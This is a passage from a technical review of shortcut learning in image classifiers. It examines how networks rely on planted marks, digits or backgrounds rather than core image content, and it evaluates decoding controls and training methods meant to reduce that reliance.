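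A network that used only the square would have scored about 10% when the brightnesses were random, so this one must have relied heavily on the digits as well. Removing the squares lowered accuracy more than randomizing their brightness. One possible reason is that, under the linear rule, a black corner looks like a square slightly darker than the one for a 9, so every clean image may contain evidence for a 9.

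The position code on Kuzushiji-MNIST reduced accuracy far more, to the level of guessing. The type of code may explain some of this difference, but we can't tell how much from these two experiments, because they used different networks and the Japanese characters are harder to learn than digits.

### Stripes and letters on X-rays

Zhang and colleagues also compared a brightness code with a pattern code on medical images. They used 5,232 chest X-rays of children, about two-thirds of which showed pneumonia, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. For the brightness code, they drew a vertical stripe 6 pixels wide, at a random distance of up to 15 pixels from the edge, with a brightness of

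$$255 - 127 \times \text{label}$$

Normal X-rays (label 0) got a white stripe, and X-rays showing pneumonia (label 1) got a grey one. The pattern code was the letters ABC on normal images and XYZ on images with pneumonia.

They fine-tuned three standard convolutional networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The table gives F-scores averaged over five runs. An F-score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

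| Network | Mark | Correct marks | Swapped marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Stripe | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.821 |
| DenseNet-121 | Letters | 0.994 | 0.426 | 0.902 |
| ResNet-18 | Stripe | 0.994 | 0.529 | 0.895 |
| ResNet-18 | Letters | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.919 |
| VGG-16 | Stripe | 0.990 | 0.719 | 0.846 |
| VGG-16 | Letters | 0.986 | 0.717 | 0.889 |

Networks trained on unmarked X-rays scored between 0.91 and 0.95 in every column. Swapping the stripes misled DenseNet-121 almost completely, and swapping the letters misled it less. VGG-16 was about equally vulnerable to both. ResNet-18's scores varied so much between runs that the difference between stripes and letters may be due to chance.

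DenseNet-121's F-score of 0.821 without a stripe (last column) could come from a nearly useless classifier. If two-thirds of the test images showed the disease, a network that labeled every X-ray as pneumonia would score 0.80. The network may also treat a missing stripe as evidence for pneumonia, since the dark edge of an X-ray is closer in shade to the grey stripe than to the white one.

On knee X-rays, the letters misled the networks more than the stripes did. Zhang and colleagues marked five grades of arthritis with stripes of five brightnesses or with five strings of letters. When they randomised the marks, the networks' average error was about 1.5 grades with stripes and 1.6 with letters, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for networks trained on clean images. One possible reason is that five brightnesses have to be closer together than two, while five strings of letters are no more alike than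 two. Neighbouring arthritis grades differed by 51 units of brightness, while the two chest classes differed by 127. A brightness code may therefore be easier to learn than a pattern code when there are few classes, but lose that advantage when there are many.

### One square, or noise everywhere

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared marks that differ in how far they spread. They trained a ResNet-18 on 2,914 chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung. They marked the images of diseased patients with faint noise over the whole image, or with a small square in either a fixed or a random place. All three marks are presence codes.

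They measured reliance on the mark as the gap between the network's detection rates for the disease in marked and unmarked images. A gap of 1 means the network detected every marked case and no unmarked ones. The first column gives the mark's prevalence, their term for how closely it was associated with the diagnosis in training.

| Prevalence | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
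| No marks in training | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

With perfect correlation, the type of mark hardly mattered. At 75% and 85% correlation, the gap for the randomly placed square was little more than half the gap for the fixed one. A randomly placed square lands on a different part of each X-ray, so it may stand out clearly on one and blend into bright tissue on another. The noise and the fixed square had similar effects, with differences well within the variation between runs.

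The networks in the first row were trained on clean images, so they had never learned a link between noise and disease, but noise still made the disease harder for them to detect. On photographs of skin lesions, their gap in the noise column was 0.409. Networks trained with noise at a prevalence of 75% or 85% had smaller gaps, of 0.253 and 0.274, so those gaps can't be taken as evidence of a learned shortcut.

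The results for placement were also less consistent on the lesion photographs. With perfect correlation, the gap was slightly larger for the randomly placed square than for the fixed one (0.844 against 0.777), but at lower prevalences it was smaller. Random placement probably makes a square somewhat harder to learn, but the size of the effect depends on the images.

To see where in the network the shortcut appeared, Boland and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of each of several layers and measured its confidence. Noise made these classifiers overconfident from the earliest layers, while the squares did so mainly in later layers. The researchers suggest that a network can detect noise from low-level features but needs more processing to identify a square. Noise would therefore count as easier by a layer-based measure such as prediction depth, even though the network relied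 about as much on the fixed square.

They also trained with random left-right flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees. A presence code should still work after these changes, and on the X-rays it did. With perfect correlation, the gap for the fixed square fell only from 1.000 to 0.979. But on the skin photographs it fell from 0.777 to 0.161, which doesn't follow from the argument about flips. The extra variety may have helped the network learn about lesions from only 1,120 photographs, but then it should have helped as much with the random square, where the gap fell only from 0.844 to 0.515.

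The effect of spread is clearer with CutMix, which replaces part of each training image with a piece of another. On X-rays with perfect correlation, CutMix lowered the gap to 0.503 for the fixed square and 0.126 for the random one, but left it at 0.993 for noise. Replacing a piece of the image can remove a small square, but the noise remains in the rest of the image.

### A handful of marked images

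In most of these benchmarks, the planted part appears in a large share of the training images, but *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tests what happens when it appears in very few. They added a pattern to between one and several thousand images of a single class in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and left all the other images unchanged. Three of the patterns were small marks, and three were random noise over the whole image, drawn once and reused. A seventh imitated the shape of a handwritten 1, but they added it to images of 0s.

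The spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of the marked class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, only one to three marked images among at least 50,000 raised the score significantly, on all three datasets and for both classes tested on each.

This test is sensitive because a rise of 0.1 often leaves the network's answer unchanged. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked images, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. The networks had learned the core part properly, because nearly all their training images had no other clue, but they had also learned the pattern, which a test on clean images would have missed.

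Noise generally produced higher scores than the small marks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that patterns spread over many pixels may be easier to learn. Noise also changes the image more, which could explain some of the difference. With pixel values from 0 to 1, adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to a black background produces a total squared change of 25. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 over a whole MNIST image produces about 261, ignoring pixels that are already white.

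The networks also learned the patterns on CIFAR-10, where training included random shifts. A shift moves a pattern by a few pixels but doesn't remove it, so a code based on the pattern's presence still works. In plots of a fully connected network's first-layer weights on MNIST, the weights on the pixels under a corner mark grew as more images were marked.

Their mathematical analysis, for linear regression, gives a reason why so few examples can be enough. The important quantity is a signal-to-noise ratio,

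$$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{sp}} \rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}$$

where x_sp is the planted pattern and σ_sp² is how much the same part of the input varies anyway. When this ratio is large, the model's response to the pattern rises steeply as soon as any training images contain it. A white square in the corner of an MNIST digit is an extreme case, because that corner is otherwise almost always black. The same square in the corner of a photograph has to compete with sky, grass and road. Position can therefore affect how easily a network learns a patch even when position isn't the code.

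### Availability and predictivity

The experiments so far usually change several properties at once. For example, a wide stripe differs from a line of text in size, contrast and shape. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) designed data that let them vary predictivity and availability separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

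Each of their examples starts from a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Both tend to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the class, and they fixed this at 90% for the core feature. They then combined the two values into an input of 100 numbers:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors. Increasing α_s amplifies the shortcut without making it more predictive. Other experiments made the core feature less available (harder to recover) by passing it through layers of a random network.

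They scored a network's reliance as 1 if its answers followed the shortcut alone, −1 if they followed the core feature alone, and 0 if they followed both equally. They then subtracted the reliance of the best linear classifier, because some use of the shortcut is reasonable when neither feature is perfect, and called the result shortcut bias.

When both features were 90% predictive, a fully connected network with nonlinear units preferred the more available one, the shortcut. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even if it was less predictive than the other feature. In one plotted example, the shortcut bias was 0.53, a large shift on a scale where going from using both features equally to using only the shortcut counts as 1. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had relatively little bias, but adding one layer of nonlinear units was enough to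 produce it.

When both features are sometimes wrong, as they are here, a linear network can keep improving until it reaches the best combination of them. That combination doesn't depend on amplification, because a weight can shrink to compensate for a larger input. The stronger input had more influence in the two-input linear model discussed earlier, but that model was either at the start of training or had features that never disagreed.

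Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, they proved, amplification causes no preference. With ReLU units, the common kind that output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

$$a_i \mu_i$$

where a_i is the amplification and μ_i increases with predictivity. For features that are 90% and 85% predictive, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to become the preferred one. At 60% predictivity, μ is 0.25, and it would need about five times. The proof relies on several approximations, and it gives the direction of the preference but not its size.

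To test the idea on images, they drew a circle and a square at random positions on a blank image and coloured each to indicate the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew from 400 pixels to five times that size. At four times the original area, the network preferred the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Because the positions were random, only the shapes' size could have made the difference.

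Size can't fully explain why networks rely on patches, though. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 3% of an MNIST image, less than the strokes of most digits, and networks still rely on it. Hermann and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a 2020 study by Malhotra, Evans and Bowers in which networks classified images by individual diagnostic pixels. A small patch may still be highly available if it always has the same shape, strong contrast and a plain background.

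Similar effects appear on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. Networks recognised birds against the wrong background more accurately when the training images had larger birds, or backgrounds that were partly removed, blurred, noisy or drained of colour. These changes did not make the bird more predictive of the label, so the improvement came from making the background less available.

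### Harder to learn or impossible to detect

Enlarging a patch or increasing its contrast changes how hard it is to learn, and the network's reliance on it can change gradually. Deep Sets can't tell which of two corners a patch is in, because moving the patch leaves the input to the final step exactly the same. More training images or a stronger correlation therefore can't help it use the patch's position. Nor can they help a network use a left-right code when images are randomly flipped, or a code made of two colours that look identical when images are converted to greyscale.

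Researchers can tell these cases apart by training the network on images whose core part comes from a randomly chosen class, so that only the patch predicts the label. If the network's accuracy on new images stays at chance however many training images it gets, it probably can't detect the code. If accuracy eventually rises, the number of training images needed is a measure of difficulty, like the code lengths that Marty and colleagues calculated for their watermark strip.

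Whether the patch's position and appearance matter depends on the architecture and training method. Deep Sets can detect a randomly placed square about as easily as a fixed one, provided the square fits within a single tile and the background is plain. A fully connected network, however, has to learn weights for each place where the square can appear.

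## Has the network learned the part it appears to ignore?

The network has often learned at least some of it. In the Dominoes experiments, making 1% of the training images conflict images was enough for a network's last layer to encode the harder half almost as well as if there had been no digit. Without any conflict images, the last layer encoded much less about the harder half when it was a photograph, and what it did encode may have been a by-product of learning the digit.

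Shah and colleagues' tests can't show whether a network has learned the photograph, because they measure only its outputs. A network may encode the photograph without using it, meaning that its internal values differ between cars and trucks. To test for this, researchers fit a new linear classifier to the last layer's values and measure its accuracy, called decoded accuracy.

### Dominoes with and without conflict images

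Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on their three Dominoes datasets, whose images show a digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle below the 0 or 1. They trained it from random weights for 500 passes through the data, at correlation strengths of 95%, 99% and 100%. Their upper limit, which they call the optimal accuracy, is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images with a black top half.

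At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, which agrees with Shah and colleagues. At 99% and 95%, the networks were much more accurate on conflict images, and more accurate still when the top half was black. Decoded accuracy was close to the optimum on all three datasets.

With about 8,000 training photographs of cars and trucks, the difference between 99% and 100% is about 80 conflict images. The network must have learned something general about cars and trucks. If it had only memorised those 80 images and used the digit for everything else, much as Shah and colleagues' networks memorised ambiguous slab examples, the memorised images would not help a classifier with new photographs.

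Decoded accuracy was also high at 100% correlation when the bottom half of the image was a digit or a piece of clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues took this as a sign that a network can represent the complex part even when its predictions don't depend on it, but their control experiment supports this for only one of the two datasets.

### A network that never saw the bottom half

The control for decoded accuracy is the digit-only baseline, a network trained on the top half alone, whose last layer is then refitted using complete images. Networks trained on complete images have to exceed this baseline's decoded accuracy.

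| Bottom half | Trained on the top digit only | Trained on complete images at 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same |

At 100% correlation, decoding provides no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes or vehicles from its training images. It does provide evidence that the network learned about the 7s and 9s, since training on complete images cut the error from about 8% to 1%. At 99% and 95% correlation, the networks beat the control on all three datasets.

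Even the result for 7s and 9s has another possible explanation. A standard ResNet rescales its internal values using averages from the training images, and the digit-only network computed those averages from images without bottom halves. Training on complete images may have improved the averages without teaching the network to distinguish a 7 from a 9. A control with a randomly chosen 7 or 9 below each digit would test this explanation, because it keeps the averages realistic but removes the link to the label.

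Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the correlation between colour and class on coloured digits, with five classes and five colours. The second row below shows worst-group accuracy after they fitted a new last layer.

| Correlation strength | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

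A few conflict images made little difference here, since 99.5% and 100% gave similar results. This may be because these networks made only five passes through the data, compared with 500 for the Dominoes, and so had little opportunity to learn from rare images. There was no control, and a network can hardly detect a digit's colour without responding to its strokes, so much of the 77.3% may come from learning the colour.

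### Retraining only the last layer

If the core part is already encoded, there should be no need to train the whole network again to make it useful. Kirichenko and colleagues turned their decoding test into a repair method called Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train a network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last.
2. Run a held-out set of images through it, with all groups equally common, and record the values that enter the last layer. Rescale each value to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
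3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the core label from these values, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat the fit ten times on random balanced subsets, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. But those networks had started from ImageNet weights, and fitting a last layer to the original ImageNet network, without training the network itself on Waterbirds, gave 88.7%. So most of the useful information about birds was already in the network before it was trained on data containing the shortcut.

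In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. After they refitted the last layers, ordinary training scored 91.1% on Waterbirds and the worst-group method scored 90%, which suggests that the worst-group method had mainly changed how the network weighted its features.

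### Separate units, and a weaker signal

Qiu and colleagues looked at what refitting the last layer changes in small networks trained on lists of +1s and −1s. The hidden units had split into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious entries and the other with large weights on the core entries. Refitting worked mostly by reducing the last layer's weights on the spurious units.

In image networks it is harder to see which pixels a unit depends on, so two new last layers were fitted, one to predict the core part and one to predict the spurious part. Very few units had large weights in both. This suggests that the units are similarly divided between the two parts, although the test did not cover earlier layers.

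The network usually kept the units that encoded the spurious part. When the correlation was strong, it kept them even with regularisation and after learning the core part well. At a correlation of about 60%, it partly forgot the spurious part.

Qiu and colleagues also calculated how much a learned shortcut weakens the training signal for the core part. Suppose the spurious part agrees with the label with probability p, and one group of units already makes the best possible use of it. The network's confidence in the spurious answer is then p. On a matching image, this leaves an error of 1 − p for the other units to correct, and on a conflict image it leaves p. Weighting each error by how common such images are gives

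$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

Without any correlation, the error would be ½ on every image. The gradient for the core part is therefore smaller by a factor of

$$4p(1-p)$$

At 90% correlation, the network starts learning the part it appears to ignore at 0.36 times the speed it would without the shortcut. The ratio falls to 0.19 at 95% and about 0.04 at 99%, where learning starts about 25 times more slowly. Learning does continue at 99%, and 500 passes through the data may be enough.

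At 100%, the factor is zero, but the best score from the spurious part, log(p/(1 − p)), is infinite at p = 1. A real network never reaches it, so some signal for the core part remains, particularly early in training, before the network is confident about the digit. The network may learn part of an easy bottom half in that time. That would fit the result for the 7s and 9s, though the calculation doesn't predict how much the network learns.

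### When the digit settles only half the question

In the Dominoes at 100% correlation, the digit alone is enough to predict the label, so the photograph adds no information. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tests a case where the digit only partly predicts the label. The photograph always determines the label, which is automobile, cat, dog or truck. In training, the digit is 1 for automobiles and cats and 2 for dogs and trucks, so it only narrows the label to two options. Du calls this imbalanced label coupling.

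The digit and photograph are not side by side. Du adds the digit as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, so the two pictures occupy the same positions. A ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 images per class, and the test set then combined every digit with every kind of photograph. The network's usual answers were:

| Photograph | With a 1 | With a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Automobile | Truck |
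| Truck | Automobile | Truck |
| Cat | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Cat | Dog |

With a 1, 99.73% of the answers were "automobile" or "cat", and the network called 99.00% of the dogs among those images cats. Du compares this to a decision tree that first uses the digit to pick a set of allowed labels, and then uses the photograph to choose between them:

$$f(x_s, x_c) = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}(x_s)} p(y' \mid x_c)$$

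Here x_s is the simple part, x_c is the complex part, and 𝒴(x_s) is the set of labels that accompanied x_s in training. The formula describes the network's answers well, but the network may compute them differently. For example, a network that added a score from the digit to a score from the photograph would give the same answers if the digit's score was large enough.

Du measures the pattern with two scores. The prediction consistency score (PCS) is the average accuracy over the true labels. The average hierarchical classification accuracy (AHCA) is calculated from one combination at a time, such as dogs with a 1. If a is the share of those images that received the more common of the two allowed labels, the combination scores

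$$\frac{a - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

and the AHCA is the average over all combinations. A network that followed the tree perfectly would have an AHCA of 100% and a PCS of 50%, because half of the test images have a digit that rules out the right answer. A network that ignored the narrowing part would have a PCS of 100%. Its AHCA would be 0%, because it would score 1 on the combinations it was trained on and −1 on the others.

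| Part that determines the label | Part that narrows it to two | AHCA | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Digit | 93.65% | 49.35% |
| Digit | Photograph | 0.93% | 99.24% |
| Digit | White corner patch | 78.05% | 49.96% |
| White corner patch | Digit | 0.00% | 100.00% |

The networks used the photograph when the digit left two possible labels, but ignored it when the digit determined the label. Likewise, they used the digit when the simpler corner patch left the label undetermined, but ignored it when the patch determined the label. In a dataset with all three, the network prioritized the patch, then the digit, then the photograph. A fully connected network behaved similarly.

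Background colour can play the same role. In training, Du inverted the colours of the digits 0 to 4, so they appeared on white, and left 5 to 9 on black. In testing, the network usually classified a 4 on black as a 9, and it classified a 3 on black as a 5.

Du then refitted the last layer of the network trained on digits and photographs, using images in which the two were unrelated.

| Network | Right label of four | Vehicle or animal |
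|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digit | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network, new last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The digit could not distinguish vehicles from animals, because each digit appeared with one vehicle class and one animal class, so the network had to learn that difference from the photographs. It learned this almost as well as the network trained on photographs alone. But the digit always distinguished automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, and the network learned much less about those differences from the photographs. Among images that it placed in the right broad category, the refitted network chose the right label about 70% of the time (68.12 divided by 97.55), compared with 89% for the network trained on photographs alone and 50% for guessing.

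Du suggests that the missing information may get lost in the middle layers, but the network may also never have computed it. It is also unclear whether the 70% came from learning the finer differences, because features that separate vehicles from animals may help a little in telling automobiles from trucks. It would be useful to run Kirichenko and colleagues' control here, using a network trained only to tell vehicles from animals.

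### Does the photograph fade with longer training?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, tracked how accurately the photograph's class could be decoded from a network during training. They paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with its own MNIST digit class and trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs, starting from weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals, they recorded the network's last-layer values on test images with random digits and fitted a logistic regression to classify the photographs from those values.

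Its accuracy peaked at about 45%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but only half of the roughly 90% that the same recipe achieves on plain CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 8.13 percentage points between passes 64 and 256.

That fall occurred when the regression lightly penalized large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't fall, but the weights became about 50 times larger. The information about the photograph was still present, but the values encoding the digit had grown so much that those encoding the photograph were tiny by comparison. If a photograph's values are 50 times smaller than a digit's, the regression needs weights 50 times larger to give them equal influence, which makes a penalty on squared weights 2,500 times larger.

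Whether a feature counts as encoded therefore depends partly on how one looks for it. Tsoy and Konstantinov divide all the last-layer values by the same number, which leaves the photograph signal weak relative to the digit signal. Deep Feature Reweighting rescales each value separately, so it would amplify a weak photograph signal if a unit carried only that signal, but not if the unit also carried the digit signal.

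Their theory gives a reason for the fading. They proved that in a network with one hidden layer and tiny starting weights, a few directions in the input come to dominate early in training. The data determine these directions, and adding hidden units doesn't increase their number. On XOR-like data, the network eventually behaves as if only the units along four such directions remained. The other units don't have to shrink for this to happen, because the dominant ones keep growing. This last step relies on an assumption about a network with four hidden units, which they support with simulations.

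With ordinary starting weights, the fall was 6.43 points, but the margin of error was wide. When about 5% of the training images had a mismatched digit, the network still favoured the digit, but the late fall disappeared. This fits Qiu and colleagues' calculation, since mismatched images keep supplying a signal about the photograph.

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features learned from digits may classify photographs better than random features do. They have no digit-only network for comparison, so the peak of 45% does not measure how much the network learned from the photographs.

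### Blocking the directions that detect digits

Yunis went back to the original MNIST-CIFAR task and looked at the weights themselves. The network was fully connected, with four layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a singular value decomposition splits the matrix into separate directions,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

where v_i is a pattern in the input, u_i is the response to it, and σ_i is the strength of that response. The idea is that the strongest patterns are the features the network relies on most.

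In the first round, Yunis trained the network normally. The two strongest patterns in its first layer were digit detectors, with little signal in the half that held the photograph. Swapping each digit for one from the other class, while keeping the label, raised the error rate to nearly 100%, but swapping the photographs had no effect. Shah and colleagues had reported the same result for larger convolutional networks.

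Yunis then blocked the three strongest input patterns in every layer except the last, reset the weights and trained again. If the columns of V are the blocked patterns, each training step uses

$$\nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

in place of the usual gradient ∇W, so the new weights can't respond to those patterns. Every further round blocked three more, for up to 50 rounds. The networks first turned to finer and finer details of the digits, and later to the photographs. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused an error rate above 70%, while the error from swapping the digits fell below 50%.

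These late networks used the photographs only after the blocking had removed most of the usable signal from the digits. Their validation error rose because the remaining features were harder to learn. The experiment shows that this architecture can learn to use the photograph without a change in the data, but not that the normally trained network was already using it.

Yunis also checked whether the early networks encoded the photograph without using it. A linear classifier fitted to the combined middle layers of five networks told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones. The difference is small given the late figure's spread of 3.9 points. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the classifier had nearly as much capacity as the original network. An untrained network might also score above 50%, since its middle layers still carry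 some information about the pixels. There is therefore little sign of a well-formed car detector in the middle layers, which is consistent with Du's suggestion that the information is lost.

### Used, encoded or learned

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of the word "learned". Shah and colleagues showed that the photograph had no visible effect on their networks' answers. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that result, and their claim is about what a new classifier can decode about the photograph from a network's features. Both can be true of the same network. But decoded accuracy is evidence of learning only when it exceeds that of the digit-only control.

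By that standard, correlation strength explains most of the results. When 1% or 5% of the images were conflict images, the Dominoes networks clearly learned the bottom half, whether it was a digit, a garment or a vehicle. At 100% correlation, only the result for the 7s and 9s is above the control. Du's experiment suggests that the strength of the correlation matters less than what the easy part leaves unexplained. The digit perfectly predicted some distinctions and gave no information about others, and the same network learned the photographs well only for the distinctions the digit couldn't predict.

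The evidence about difficulty is weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core part can be decoded at 100% correlation unless it is much harder than the digit, as a photograph is. Clothing can be decoded, but their control means this isn't evidence that the network learned it. That leaves one pair, whose halves look unusually similar because both are white strokes on black. Detectors for the strokes of a 0 or a 1 may need little adjustment to separate a 7 from a 9, regardless of how the two tasks compare in difficulty.

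The distinction between encoded and learned matters less to someone who wants to repair a network, because a last layer that separates coats from dresses is useful wherever its features came from. But when the shortcut was perfect and the core part was a photograph, refitting the last layer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Recovering the rest would require changing the layers below.

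## Can a different way of training make the network use the other part?

Several changes to training partly shift a network's reliance from the digit to the photograph, but the standard techniques for making networks more accurate or robust don't. Most of the methods that work use information that a perfectly correlated training set lacks. Either the training set contains some conflict images, or the experimenter uses images in which only one part predicts the label to steer training or choose among the results.

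### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on slab data, in two versions that gave opposite results.

In one version, every feature was a 5-slab, so no feature was simpler than the others. The training set was small enough that a single network reached only about 75% accuracy. Networks with different random starting weights learned to use different slabs, and combining five or ten networks raised accuracy by about 15 or 20 percentage points. The other version had several 7-slabs and one linear feature that was uninformative in half of the examples, which limits a classifier using only that feature to 75%. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% because every network used the linear feature and made the same mistakes.

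They didn't try ensembles on MNIST-CIFAR, but if no network's score depends on the photograph, the average of those scores can't depend on it either.

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a slightly altered version, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible. This might seem promising, since a classifier that used both the digit and the photograph should be harder to fool. Shah and colleagues trained three convolutional networks this way on MNIST-CIFAR, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Accuracy on attacked images rose from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the photograph. With one part randomised, they scored about 50%. (The results table labels this as randomising the photograph, but 50% fits the paper's conclusion only if the digit was randomised.)

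The size of the allowed change may explain why. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 and lower a white one to 0.7, but a threshold at 0.5 still recovers the digit. The same attacker can make two regions of a photograph identical if they differ by less than 0.6, which would erase much of a car. The attack therefore makes the photograph less reliable than the digit, so training against it further pushes the network toward using the digit.

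A slab experiment avoids this problem because its complex features were more robust than its simple ones. Each example had ten 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slabs with wider gaps. The best classifier using only the 5-slabs could withstand changes of size 0.30, and one using all twenty features could withstand 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to resist changes of up to 0.25 using the 5-slabs alone. From 0.30 upwards they also needed the 7-slabs, but they didn't learn them, and their accuracy fell to 50%. Shah and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation difficulties.

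### Penalising complexity

Another approach is to control simplicity directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how much a network's output bends as one image gradually turns into another:

1. Pick two training images and blend them in varying proportions, from all of one to all of the other.
2. Record the network's output for each blend.
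3. Fit a polynomial to these outputs, written as a sum of standard curves called Chebyshev polynomials, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. T₀ is flat, T₁ is a straight line, and later ones have more bends.
4. Multiply the absolute size of each coefficient by its degree and add up the results.

If c_k is the coefficient of T_k and K is the highest degree allowed, the total, called the effective degree, is

$$\text{ED} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} |c_k|\, k$$

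An output that rises in a straight line from −1 to 1 is T₁ and has an effective degree of 1. One that rises from −1 to 1, falls back to −1 and rises to 1 again can be T₃, which has an effective degree of 3. Averaging the effective degree over many pairs of images gives a penalty that can be added to the training loss.

The penalty works well in other settings. It raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, and it improved the average accuracy of two larger pretrained models on five altered or unusual versions of ImageNet by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues expected it to fail when the simpler feature is the less robust one, and they tested this on MNIST-CIFAR.

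| Test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| Digit randomised | 48.05% | 47.95% |
| Photograph randomised | 99.85% | 99.90% |

There was no reason to expect the penalty to help. The digit already predicts every training label, so switching to the photograph can't reduce the error. If recognising a vehicle takes a function that bends more sharply, switching would also increase the penalty. In terms of description length, the penalty makes the complex rule longer without improving its fit to the labels.

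The experiment can't show that the penalty makes shortcuts worse, because the ordinary network already didn't use the photograph. A training set with a correlation of 90% or 95% would leave room for the network's use of the photograph to fall. It would also test whether the penalty makes a network less likely to memorise individual conflict images.

### Learning a different activation function

If a bias towards simple functions causes the problem, weakening that bias might help. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the activation function inside each unit. Shah and colleagues had tried four standard activation functions on slab data without success, but Teney and colleagues learn the function's shape from the data.

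The function consists of straight lines joining about 50 points between −5 and 5, and the height of each point is learned. An inner loop trains a new network from random weights, using the current function. An outer loop then measures the network's error on separate validation images and adjusts the heights to reduce it. After many rounds, the function is fixed and can be used to train new networks in the ordinary way.

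For the shortcut experiment, they combined MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures from all ten classes. In training, both the digit and the photograph predicted the label. They used two validation sets, one where only the digit predicted the label and one where only the photograph did, to obtain two activation functions. They compared these with ReLU, the usual choice, in a small fully connected network with one layer of 32 units.

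When only the photograph was informative, the ReLU network got about 10% of the images right, which is chance. Networks with learned activation functions relied more on whichever part of the image the functions had been optimised for. Constraining the size of each layer's weights made the difference clearer. Teney and colleagues used the same training algorithm with every activation function, so they conclude that gradient descent doesn't make shortcut learning inevitable.

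The function optimised for photographs didn't make the network use them as well as it could, since the network's accuracy stayed below that of one trained on images where only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mostly on the digit, so the result depends on stopping early.

The validation images also reveal which part is the right one. The final network can't learn much about individual cars or cats from them, because they affect it only through a curve defined by about 50 numbers. It has to learn the photographs from images that also contain a helpful digit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that architecture affects which of the two parts a network uses, but it doesn't provide a way to avoid a shortcut that nobody has identified, and Teney and colleagues don't claim that it does.

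### Taking larger steps

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* finds that larger steps make networks rely less on shortcuts. The paper uses a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit does not match the photograph in 10% of the training images. The experimenters trained each network until it classified every training image correctly, then tested it on images with unrelated digits, where a network that used only the digit would score 10%.

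The supplement to *Large Learning Rates* gives the lowest and highest accuracies across the learning rates tried:

| Network | Conflict images in training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 10% | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 10% | 24.5% | 41.7% |
| ResNet50 | 10% | 23.3% | 34.4% |
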